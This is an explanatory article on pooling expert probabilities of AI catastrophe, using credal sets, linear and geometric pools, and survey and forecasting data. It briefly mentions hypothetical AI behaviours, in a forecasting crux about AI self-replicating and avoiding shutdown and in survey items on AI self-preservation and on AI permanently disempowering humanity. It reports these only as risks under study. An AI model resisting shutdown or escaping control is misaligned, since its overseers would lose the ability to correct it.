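# Representing expert disagreement about AI risk as a set of probabilities

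## Credences, credal sets and the two ways to summarise a panel

A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one state of opinion, of a person or of a group. Philosophers and statisticians developed the idea, now usually called imprecise probability, for cases where a single number would seem more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. Its main developers include the philosopher Isaac Levi, who began publishing on it in the 1970s, and the statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book popularised the name. It is natural to try the idea on expert opinion about AI risk, since experts' probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe range from almost zero to above one half. People who report these probabilities usually reduce them to an average or a median. The alternative is to keep every expert's probability and reason with the whole set.

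### A probability for something that happens once or never

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, in the form of a probability. For coin tosses or common diseases one can check a credence against frequencies. Nobody has a record of past civilisations that built advanced AI, so a credence about AI catastrophe has to mean something else. The usual answer goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti and makes it a betting rate. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives, your credence in a claim is the number α at which you would as soon take either side of a bet: win 1 − α if the claim is true and lose α if it is false, or the reverse. Someone with a credence of 20% would pay anything up to 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true, and would sell the same ticket for anything above that. (Nobody will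 be around to collect on human extinction, so here the bet is strictly a thought experiment.)

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that people who quote a P(doom) generally mean human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity or the collapse of civilisation, and that there is no standard method for arriving at the number. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) treats these outcomes as separate endpoints rather than as steps on one scale of damage. Two people who both say 10% can therefore be referring to different outcomes.

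*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study that is the running example from here on, shows how much the wording matters. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts. At the end of the project, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned expert put it at 20%. Catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. This definition excludes a future in which AI systems permanently hold all power while several million people live on in a rich economy, though anyone who regards permanent disempowerment as doom would include it.

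The researchers also asked about the next thousand years and a wider class of harms, including large falls in population and very low well-being. The medians were now 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, so the gap between the same two groups shrank from a factor of 167 to a factor of about 1.3. Several p(doom) figures therefore need to share a definition and a date before anyone combines them into an average or a set, because otherwise part of the apparent disagreement is about what "doom" means.

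### From a panel to a credal set

A probability function assigns a number to every claim in some domain. It gives 1 to what is certain, and the probability that one of several mutually exclusive claims is true is the sum of their individual probabilities. Each expert on a panel has a whole function of this kind, because someone with a credence of 20% in catastrophe also has credences about when powerful AI will arrive, whether governments will react, and so on. Together, the experts' functions form a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests thinking of the set as a "credal committee", which is close to a literal description when the functions come from a panel of experts.

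The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Treat each group in the study as if it were one expert, and the set has two members, a lower probability of 0.12% and an upper probability of 20%. For the opposite event, no catastrophe, the bounds are 80% and 99.88%, since the upper probability of an event is always one minus the lower probability of its negation. (Both headline figures are medians. A set built from all 22 individual forecasts would be at least as wide.)

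The bounds also have a betting interpretation. In *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, de Cooman and Zaffalon follow Walley in taking the lower probability as the highest rate at which someone is disposed to bet on an event, and the upper probability as one minus the highest rate for betting against it. In the two-group example, the holder of the set buys the one-dollar ticket below 0.12 cents, sells it above 20 cents, and does neither in between. A person with a single credence of 10% buys below 10 cents, sells above 10 cents, and is indifferent only at exactly 10 cents.

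The set can contain only the two experts' functions or also the opinions that lie between them. The convex hull of a panel consists of the experts' functions and every weighted average of them. If *p* and *q* are the two functions, it contains λ*p* + (1 − λ)*q* for every λ from 0 to 1, and in the example these averages fill the interval from 0.12% to 20%. Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, makes convexity part of the definition of a credal state. Levi's reason, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, is that a weighted average looks like a possible resolution of the conflict, and people who suspend judgement should not rule out possible resolutions in advance. The case for weighted arithmetic averages in particular is less than clear, according to the appendix, and the point remains in dispute. Including the averages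 does not change the bounds, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers that go into it.

For one yes-or-no event, the hull is an interval and can fairly be called "the range". With three or more possible outcomes, giving an interval for each outcome is only a shorthand for the hull. In an example Levi borrows from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and so can the probability of drawing yellow. But every member of the set gives black and yellow a combined probability of exactly 2/3, which the two intervals alone leave out.

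### Confidence intervals and distributions over probabilities

A range from 0.12% to 20% shows the lowest and highest credences on a panel, whereas a 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would capture the true value of some quantity in 95% of repeated samples. If 22 people answer a survey, half with 0.12% and half with 20%, the 95% confidence interval for the mean answer runs from roughly 6% to 14%. With 2,200 people split the same way, the interval shrinks to between 9.6% and 10.5%. The larger survey estimates the average answer more precisely, but no respondent in either survey has a credence inside the interval. The range stays the same as more people are asked, unless a new answer falls outside it and widens it.

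A credal set also differs from a probability distribution over probabilities. Someone might be 50% confident that 0.12% is the right figure and 50% confident that 20% is. For a single bet, they will act exactly like someone whose estimate is the weighted average, about 10.1%. A credal set assigns no weights to its members, so it provides no such average and no reason to favour the middle of the range over the ends.

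Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed one intermediate approach in 1982, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They would rank the probabilities in a set by reliability and ignore those whose reliability falls below a threshold. In one of their examples, you have heard that one player in a tennis match is far better than the other, but not which one. Probabilities near 0 and near 1 that the first server wins are then fairly reliable, and those around one half are less so, even though one half is the average. An expert panel that has split into two camps is somewhat similar.

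### Is one member of the set the right one?

Levi's 1985 paper is largely a complaint that people use sets of probabilities for two purposes without noticing the difference. On the first reading, one probability function is correct, and the members of the set are rival hypotheses about which one it is. Levi describes the correct function as hidden in a black box, a metaphor he borrows from the statistician I. J. Good. De Cooman and Zaffalon call the premise behind this reading the "assumption of ideal precision", and they decline to make it. On the second reading, the opinion itself is indeterminate. Several functions are "permissible" for calculating expected values, and none of them is the true one. Lyon (2015), in *Vague Credence*, illustrates the difference with a marble weighed on a poor scale, where the imprecision is in the scale, and a cloud, which even a perfect instrument could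 not measure precisely because it has no exact edge.

Levi defends indeterminate opinions on the grounds that a person may see clearly that the evidence does not support any particular number, and may judge that picking one would be arbitrary. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias illustrate this. A person restricted to single credences is likely to give heads one half in both cases, whereas a person using sets gives exactly one half for the first coin and everything from 0 to 1 for the second. Defenders of single credences reply that the two opinions already differ in how they respond to new evidence, since one more toss should barely move the first and should move the second a good deal. That is true, but it gives no reason for many people's preference for betting on the fair coin.

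The two readings also permit different choices. Suppose someone in the urn example chooses first between $100 if the ball is red and $100 if it is black, then between $100 if it is red or yellow and $100 if it is black or yellow. Many people take red in the first choice and black-or-yellow in the second. No single probability function makes both the better bet, because if red is more likely than black, then red-or-yellow is more likely than black-or-yellow. Someone who believes that one function in the set is right, and acts on a best estimate of it, has to use the same estimate for both choices. On Levi's reading, each choice is best under some permissible function, and rationality doesn't require the function to be the same for both.

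A panel complicates this slightly, because each participant in the study gave a number, so nobody's introspection has failed. The black-box reading has to become a claim about evidence, namely that the evidence about AI supports one credence and at least one camp has misjudged it. On the other reading, the group as a whole has no single opinion. Levi held that a person torn between two views is in the same condition as a divided committee. *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* (Rinard 2013) compares a set of this kind to the admissible ways of making a vague word precise. A claim is settled if it holds on all of them, but not if it holds on only some. By that standard, it is settled between the two groups that a catastrophe by 2100 is less likely than not, but unsettled whether its probability is above one in a hundred.

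### Two averages, and what an average is for

Most people who pool expert opinion want one number, and there are two standard ways to get it. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean. With equal weights, the two-group example gives (0.12% + 20%) / 2, or 10.1%. The geometric pool takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales these means to sum to one. In the same example, the geometric means are √(0.0012 × 0.20) = 0.0155 for catastrophe and √(0.9988 × 0.80) = 0.894 for no catastrophe. After rescaling, the pooled probability of catastrophe is 0.0155 / (0.0155 + 0.894), or 1.7%.

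So two reasonable averages of the same two numbers differ by a factor of six. A linear pool would have to give the sceptics 92% of the weight to match the geometric pool's 1.7%. The linear pool is also barely affected by how small a small probability is. If the sceptics had said 0.012% instead of 0.12%, the linear pool would have fallen only from 10.1% to 10.0%, while the geometric pool would have fallen from 1.7% to about 0.5%.

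Which pooling method to prefer depends on what the pooled opinion is for, the question with which Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) begin their survey, *Opinion Pooling*. A minister may want a summary of what the experts think, and 10.1% is a poor one because it is half of one group's figure and 84 times the other's. The directors of a company may need a compromise that they can act on and all answer for, and equal weights are appealing here because they seem fair. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a procedure but not as a way of getting at the truth, and that geometric pooling can be justified in the second way. Sometimes it is sensible not to average at all. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine an intelligence service in which each officer sees some of the reports and the chief sees all of them. If they all began with the same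 opinions, the service may as well act on the chief's credence, even though it doesn't summarise the officers' opinions.

Researchers who disagree may instead want a shared starting point for their investigation. If they start from 0.12%, the concerned experts can fairly object that this assumes the answer, and the sceptics can say the same about 20%. Levi (2002), in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View*, argues that people can defend a change in prior probabilities without begging the question only if indeterminate probabilities are allowed. A set of probabilities perhaps has the most direct appeal when used as this shared starting point.

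Finally, an outsider may want to use the experts' numbers as evidence for what to believe. Even the full range of those numbers can then be the wrong answer. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% sure of it. Intuitively, the doctor should become more than 97% sure, which is outside the range of the two opinions.

Keeping the range of expert opinion shows disagreement that an average can hide. The two-group panel has the same linear pool as a panel on which every expert says 10.1%, so a reader who sees only the average cannot tell a consensus from a deep split. However, the range does not show how many experts hold each view. If the panel had 21 sceptics at 0.12% and one concerned expert at 20%, the linear pool would fall to 1.0%, but the range would not change. The range also makes it harder to decide what to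 do. Suppose a safety rule is justified only if the risk is above 5%. With the evenly split panel, a regulator who relies on the linear pool adopts the rule, and one who relies on the geometric pool does not. A regulator who keeps the whole range finds the two groups on opposite sides of the threshold and needs another criterion to decide.

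## What the published estimates of AI catastrophe look like

The two-group example suggests that experts on AI risk fall into two camps with nobody in between. If their estimates are instead spread evenly from low to high, the average is at least close to some expert's opinion, and the range has fewer gaps. The published estimates come from surveys, forecasting projects and public statements, and hardly any two cover the same event by the same date.

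### Surveys and forecasts from 2022 and 2023

The largest collection of probabilities dates from October 2023. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals to take a survey, and 2,778 did. The group asked a random 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (Grace, Sandkühler et al., *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

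That question had no deadline. Another 655 respondents answered the same question with a 100-year limit, and the paper's 2024 preprint gives their median as 5% and their mean as 14.4%. A further 661 people estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so these answers should have been lower if anything, but the median was 10% and the mean 19.4%. The median doubled mostly because people tend to answer in round numbers, which makes the change in wording look more influential than it was. On the original question, 47% of people gave 10% or more, and on this one 51% did, which was just enough to move the median from 5% to the next popular answer.

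Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, that about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end, and that people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had the same median of 5%. These points defend the median well but the tails less well, because a few missing sceptics or extra enthusiasts would affect the tails more.

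AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ, written after the 2023 results came out in a journal, still lists the 2024 results as "coming soon". Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated various threats and estimated their probabilities. Superforecasters are people with exceptionally good records in forecasting competitions, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Grace and colleagues list the median probabilities of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38% for the 88 superforecasters, 3% for the AI experts, 2% for the nuclear and biological risk experts, and 4.75% for the 15 general existential risk specialists. The 95% confidence interval for the AI experts' median runs from 0.49% to 10%, a roughly twentyfold range.

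The institute also found that the format of the question can matter more than who answers it. It gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for their answers in the form "1 in X". Their extinction probabilities were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way, a much larger gap than the factor of 167 in the two-group example. AI Impacts points out that nobody seems to have replicated this result, and that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or slightly higher than those of other AI researchers.

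That example comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up project in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute deliberately recruited two groups that strongly disagreed. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned group 31. The institute reports that over eight weeks the sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk, not because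 of anything the sceptics had told them.

Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could replicate autonomously and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

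### Estimates from 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine respondents agreed to make their answers public. These answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%, a mean of 34% and a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The question did not mention AI, though people often quote the 25% as an estimate of AI risk, and at least one respondent was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The attendees have also built careers on the belief that these risks are serious.

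*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked the panel about an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The answers depend on how fast AI improves up to 2030. If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it comes to match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. So two people could agree about what each kind of AI would do and still report very different overall probabilities because they expect different rates of progress.

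The usual order of the groups reverses for a much smaller disaster. The median superforecaster on the panel gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the public. Other surveys also report higher probabilities when the threshold for a disaster is lower. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which a panel revises its answers over several rounds. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Examples of a catastrophe included a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

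Estimates depend as much on who is asked as on which outcome they are asked about. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on the audience of a talk at Harvard, who answered nearly the same question as the 1,321 AI researchers. Before the talk, their median answer was in the 40–60% bracket and their mean was 50.5%. These figures are weak evidence of what either AI researchers or the public think, because the respondents had chosen to attend a talk on AI existential risk and answered more than two years after the researchers did.

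Two other recent surveys contain no probability that could go into a credal set. A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries what worried them most about AI. According to the team's account in the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, existential risk was not the researchers' main worry. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts median, because someone can put the risk of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported on a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A person could hold that policy preference whether they put the probability of catastrophe at 1% or 50%.

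Kauk asked 241 language models the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was 10%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the standard deviation among the researchers. Kauk suspects that the models reflect an average of what people have written. If so, someone who asks a chatbot for the risk will get an answer that suggests more agreement than there is among experts.

| Source and date | People | Event | Median | Mean | Spread |
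|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% | 16.2% | Standard deviation 23 points |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | – | 95% interval for the median 0.10–0.75% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | – | 95% interval for the median 0.49–10% |
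| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 | 11 sceptics | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% | – | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2023 | 11 concerned experts | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 20% | – | – |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% | 34% | Standard deviation 24 points |
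| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts | Over 10% of people die, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress), 10% (rapid) | – | – |

### Field's two outlooks

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the most direct support for the idea that experts fall into two camps. Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in machine learning, and asked how far they agreed with nine statements on a five-point scale. People who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, and that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Those who expected AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Field calls the first outlook "AI as controllable tool" and the second "AI as uncontrollable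 agent". People with the first outlook were less familiar with AI safety concepts such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different final goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals.

These are clusters of beliefs, which do not imply two clusters of people. Even if everyone sat on a single line from unconcerned to very concerned, with most people near the middle, people towards the unconcerned end would tend to agree that the risks are overstated and that we can turn AIs off, and people towards the other end would tend to reject both claims. Their answers would correlate in the way Field found, although the distribution of people would have only one peak.

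The published averages also don't show whether experts fall into two camps. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the mean was 3.13 out of 5 and the standard deviation 1.19. Answers spread equally over all five options would have given a standard deviation of 1.41, and a roughly even split between 1 and 5 would have given about 2, so the sample was not polarised to the extremes. Two milder camps remain possible, because half the people answering 2 and half answering 4 would give a standard deviation of only 1.0. The survey also cannot show whether P(doom) has two peaks, because Field did not ask for probabilities.

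The biggest difference on this statement is between safety researchers, who averaged 1.57, and academics and industry staff, who averaged 3.27 and 3.57. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample. Most of them came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge, whereas most of the people Field contacted were authors at a machine learning conference.

### What a test for two peaks needs

Testing whether estimates have more than one peak requires the individual answers, because very different distributions can share a median and a mean. The dip test, developed by the statisticians J. A. and P. M. Hartigan, uses the curve that gives the share of answers at or below each value. If the distribution has one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The test finds the curve of this shape that fits the data best and measures the largest vertical distance between the two,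 called the "dip". If the dip is larger than chance would usually produce in a sample of the same size from a flat distribution, there is evidence of more than one peak.

A mixture model describes the data as a combination of two bell curves, and a test then shows whether it improves on one bell curve by enough to justify the extra parameters. This test can mislead, because two bell curves often fit a single lopsided hump better than one does. Two distinct groups also may not produce two peaks, because two bell curves of equal size and standard deviation merge into one hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart.

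Either method can give opposite results on different scales. The log-odds of a probability *p* is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and on this scale the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as long as the step from 9% to 50%. Suppose the answers in each camp of the two-group example form a bell curve in log-odds, centred on 0.12% and 20%, with a standard deviation of 2. Roughly two thirds of each camp then give odds within a factor of about seven of their camp's median. The centres are 5.3 units apart, which is more than two standard deviations, so the combined curve has two peaks, with a trough about a fifth lower between them. When the same answers are plotted as ordinary probabilities, the low ones are squeezed into a tiny interval next to zero, and the curve has a single peak at about 0.002% and falls from there to 100%.

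No scale for comparing these probabilities is neutral. Log-odds are the natural scale for someone who thinks the difference between one in a thousand and one in a hundred is important. The ordinary probability scale may be more relevant to someone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, because expected losses rise in proportion to the probability.

People tend to round their answers to numbers like 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, so a large survey has a spike at each of them and gaps between. An answer of 50% can also mean "I have no idea". The dip test, which checks whether a distribution has more than one peak, assumes continuous data, and with over a thousand answers it may well detect several peaks that only reflect rounding. One remedy is to replace each answer with a random value from the interval it probably stands for, run the test, and repeat this many times to see whether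 the peaks remain.

At the low end, rounding and the choice of scale can together make sceptics look like a separate camp. AI Impacts accepts that many of the 0% and 1% answers in its survey might be better represented as tiny fractions of a percent. This rounding hardly affects the median or the mean, though a single answer of 0% is enough to set the lower bound of a credal set. In log-odds, 0% becomes negative infinity, so an analyst has to replace it with a finite value. Kauk draws every answer of 0.1% or less at the bottom of a logarithmic axis, which is sensible for a chart. But if most people who think the risk is below 1% write either 0% or 1%, a test on data in that form will find one cluster at 0.1%, another at 1%, and almost nothing between them.

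### One sample or several

No test has found two peaks in the distribution of estimates within a single published sample. Estimates do differ clearly between groups that researchers recruited in different ways.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey is the best place to look for two peaks, because it is large and recruited all its respondents in the same way. Grace and colleagues do not report a test for two peaks, although the individual answers are public. For a rough check from the summary figures, a beta distribution, a common model for quantities between 0 and 1, matches the survey's mean of 16.2% and standard deviation of 23 points when its two parameters are about 0.25 and 1.31. This curve has one peak, at zero, and declines steadily from there. Its median is 4.6% and its 95th percentile is about 70%, compared with 5% and 70% in the survey. In log-odds, the curve also has one peak, at about 16%.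 The summary figures can therefore be explained without two camps of respondents, although they might not reveal a small second peak.

The persuasion tournament included only 29 AI experts. Their answers for 2100 were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale between about one in a thousand and near certainty, apart from two people who were far lower. The superforecasters also disagreed widely, with answers that differed by many orders of magnitude. Their median was lower than the experts', but the ranges of individual answers in the two groups overlap.

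The summit survey comes closest to showing a second peak. The most common answers were between 20% and 29%, and a second cluster was at 50% and above, including nine people at 70% or more. With only 59 respondents and a cluster that starts at a round number, the second peak could easily be due to chance and rounding. Even if it is real, it separates worried people from very worried people, as everyone gave at least 5%.

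The two peaks in the adversarial collaboration come from its design. The institute chose 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts because they disagreed. If it had recruited 20 sceptics and two concerned experts, the concerned peak would have almost disappeared. The project is good evidence that thoughtful people can argue for weeks and hardly converge, but it cannot show how common either opinion is.

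Public statements are another source of false clusters. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher's resignation letter drew wide attention to such numbers, and Axios collected several in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate for extinction was 10–20%, and Elon Musk had put the risk as high as 20%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% for extinction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

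Some estimates are higher. In *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) cites an estimate of about 50%, with no stated time horizon, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Klainerman also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes a 75% probability of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

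On one chart, these numbers would form a cluster from 10% to 25% and another from 50% to 75%. The two highest estimates are conditional on nobody slowing down, so an unconditional estimate from the same people should be lower unless they think a slowdown is impossible or useless. "Over 10%" and "at least 10%" are lower bounds, and a chart that shows them at 10% creates part of the lower cluster. Such a collection also includes few sceptics, because people who think the risk is negligible have less reason to publish a number. When they do, it tends to be something like Yann LeCun's "below 1%", which could mean 0.9% or one in a billion.

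The median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave an estimate of 5%, which falls between the sceptics' median of 0.12% and the concerned experts' median of 20%, as do many of the other responses. The convex hull of a credal set built from that survey adds few new opinions, because real people already hold most of the values in between. If the set is built from the two medians alone, the hull adds only opinions that neither group has expressed.

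## What a single pooled probability cannot preserve

Once someone publishes an average of expert opinion, such as a 10% probability of AI catastrophe, readers tend to revise it when new evidence arrives, split it between different kinds of catastrophe and multiply it by other probabilities. Linear and geometric pools can each give wrong results when used in these ways, sometimes on points where every expert agrees. Statisticians and philosophers have proposed conditions that a pooling rule should meet. With three or more possible outcomes, the only rule that meets all six conditions below is to adopt one expert's probabilities and ignore the rest.

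### Six conditions

Suppose there are n experts with probability functions P₁, …, Pₙ, and a pooling rule F that combines them into one function, P = F(P₁, …, Pₙ). A "world" is an outcome described in as much detail as the experts consider, and an event is a set of worlds. The last two columns of the table apply to pools that give weight to more than one expert.

| Condition | In symbols | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
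|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | If P₁ = … = Pₙ, then P = P₁ | Yes | Yes |
| Zero preservation | If Pᵢ(A) = 0 for every expert i, then P(A) = 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Eventwise dependence | P(A) = D(P₁(A), …, Pₙ(A)), where the function D may differ between events | Yes | No |
| Marginalisation | F(P₁′, …, Pₙ′) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)′, where ′ means "with some detail dropped" | Yes | No |
| External Bayesianity | F(P₁ᴸ, …, Pₙᴸ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)ᴸ, where ᴸ means "updated on shared evidence L" | No | Yes |
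| Preservation of agreed independence | If Pᵢ(A and B) = Pᵢ(A) × Pᵢ(B) for every expert i, then P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B) | No | No |

The unanimity condition is hard to object to when the experts have the same evidence. If each expert reached 90% from different evidence, the combined evidence may justify more than 90%, and Dietrich and List drop the condition in that case. A stronger version applies to each event separately, so if every expert gives an event 20%, the pool should too, whatever else they disagree about. The linear pool satisfies this version, but the geometric pool doesn't.

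Zero preservation means that if every expert gives an outcome zero probability, the pool does too. In a geometric pool, a single expert's 0% makes the pooled probability zero, even if a thousand others gave positive estimates. Dietrich and List therefore use the geometric pool only for experts who give every world a positive probability.

Eventwise dependence means that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. This lets a panel deal with one event at a time. It also stops whoever sets the questions from changing the pooled probability of snow by adding a question about hail, to use Dietrich and List's example. One of their objections to eventwise dependence is that some events are arbitrary compounds. A panel's probability for "snow or wind" should arguably depend on what its members think about snow and about wind, which their probabilities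 for the compound don't reveal.

The marginalisation condition requires that the level of detail not affect the pooled result. If experts give separate probabilities to extinction and to a lesser disaster, an analyst should get the same total whether they pool the probabilities and then add them, or add them for each expert and then pool. The statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that this condition is equivalent to eventwise dependence.

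### Updating before or after pooling

External Bayesianity comes from Madansky's *Externally Bayesian Groups*, a 1964 memo for the RAND Corporation. Madansky wanted a group's decisions to look, to an outsider, like those of a single person who updates by Bayes' theorem. Let L(w) be the probability of the evidence if w is the actual world. Updating multiplies each P(w) by L(w), then divides by the sum of these products over all worlds so that the new probabilities add up to one. If there are only two worlds, this multiplies their odds by the ratio of their L values.

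Suppose both groups in the two-group example think a new finding is five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If their estimates are pooled before the update, the linear pool starts at 10.1%, or odds of 0.112. Multiplying by five gives odds of 0.559, or a probability of 35.9%. If the groups update first, the sceptics go from 0.12% to 0.60% and the concerned experts from 20% to 55.6%, for an average of 28.1%. Anyone who controls when the panel hears about the finding can therefore change the pooled probability by almost eight percentage points. The geometric pool gives 8.0% in either order, because it raises each expert's factor of five to the power of that expert's weight, and the weights sum to one, so the product is still five.

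With a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, pooling before updating on evidence gives the same result as pooling afterwards only in special cases. Elkin and Pettigrew report Madansky's result that, for two experts, the order makes no difference only if one expert has all the weight, they agree on how likely the evidence was, or they agree on how likely the event is given the evidence.

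Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that this counts against linear pooling. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horses, but Daniel was confident that Sugar won yesterday's race and Fang was not. They then read in a newspaper that Sugar won. Daniel now has the better record and seems to deserve more weight. Howard Raiffa proved that linear pooling makes this adjustment if one pools first and updates afterwards. Each expert's new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability that the expert had given to the evidence. In the two-group example, the concerned experts had given the finding about 1.8 times the probability that the sceptics had, so their weight rises from 50% to 64%. Averaging the updated opinions with the new weights gives 35.9% again.

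A panel can use linear pooling consistently, provided it lets the weights change. People who average survey answers normally go back to equal weights each time they repeat the survey, which breaks that consistency. The condition applies only where the experts agree about L. If the sceptics think the finding is equally likely either way, the experts don't share an update that the panel could apply.

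### Splitting one outcome into two

When there are more than two outcomes, geometric pooling can change a probability that all the experts agree on. Suppose one expert gives 1% to extinction, 19% to a lesser disaster and 80% to neither, and another gives 19%, 1% and 80%. Both put the chance of some disaster at 20% and disagree only about which kind to expect. The geometric means are √(0.01 × 0.19) = 0.0436 for extinction, the same for the lesser disaster, and 0.8 for neither. These sum to 0.887, so after rescaling them to sum to 1, each disaster has a probability of 4.9%. The pooled chance of some disaster is therefore 9.8%, about half the 20% that both experts gave.

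If the same two people had given probabilities only for "disaster" and "no disaster", their geometric pool would have been 20%. The geometric mean of two different numbers is smaller than their arithmetic mean. Outcomes on which the experts disagree therefore lose probability, and rescaling gives most of the lost probability to the outcome on which they agree. With a sharper disagreement, 0.1% against 19.9%, the pooled chance of disaster falls to 3.4%. Milder disagreements shift the pool less. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters agree on a 50% chance of no rain, but one gives heavy rain 1/6 and light rain 1/3 while the other gives the reverse. Pooling moves the 50% by only about 1.5 points.

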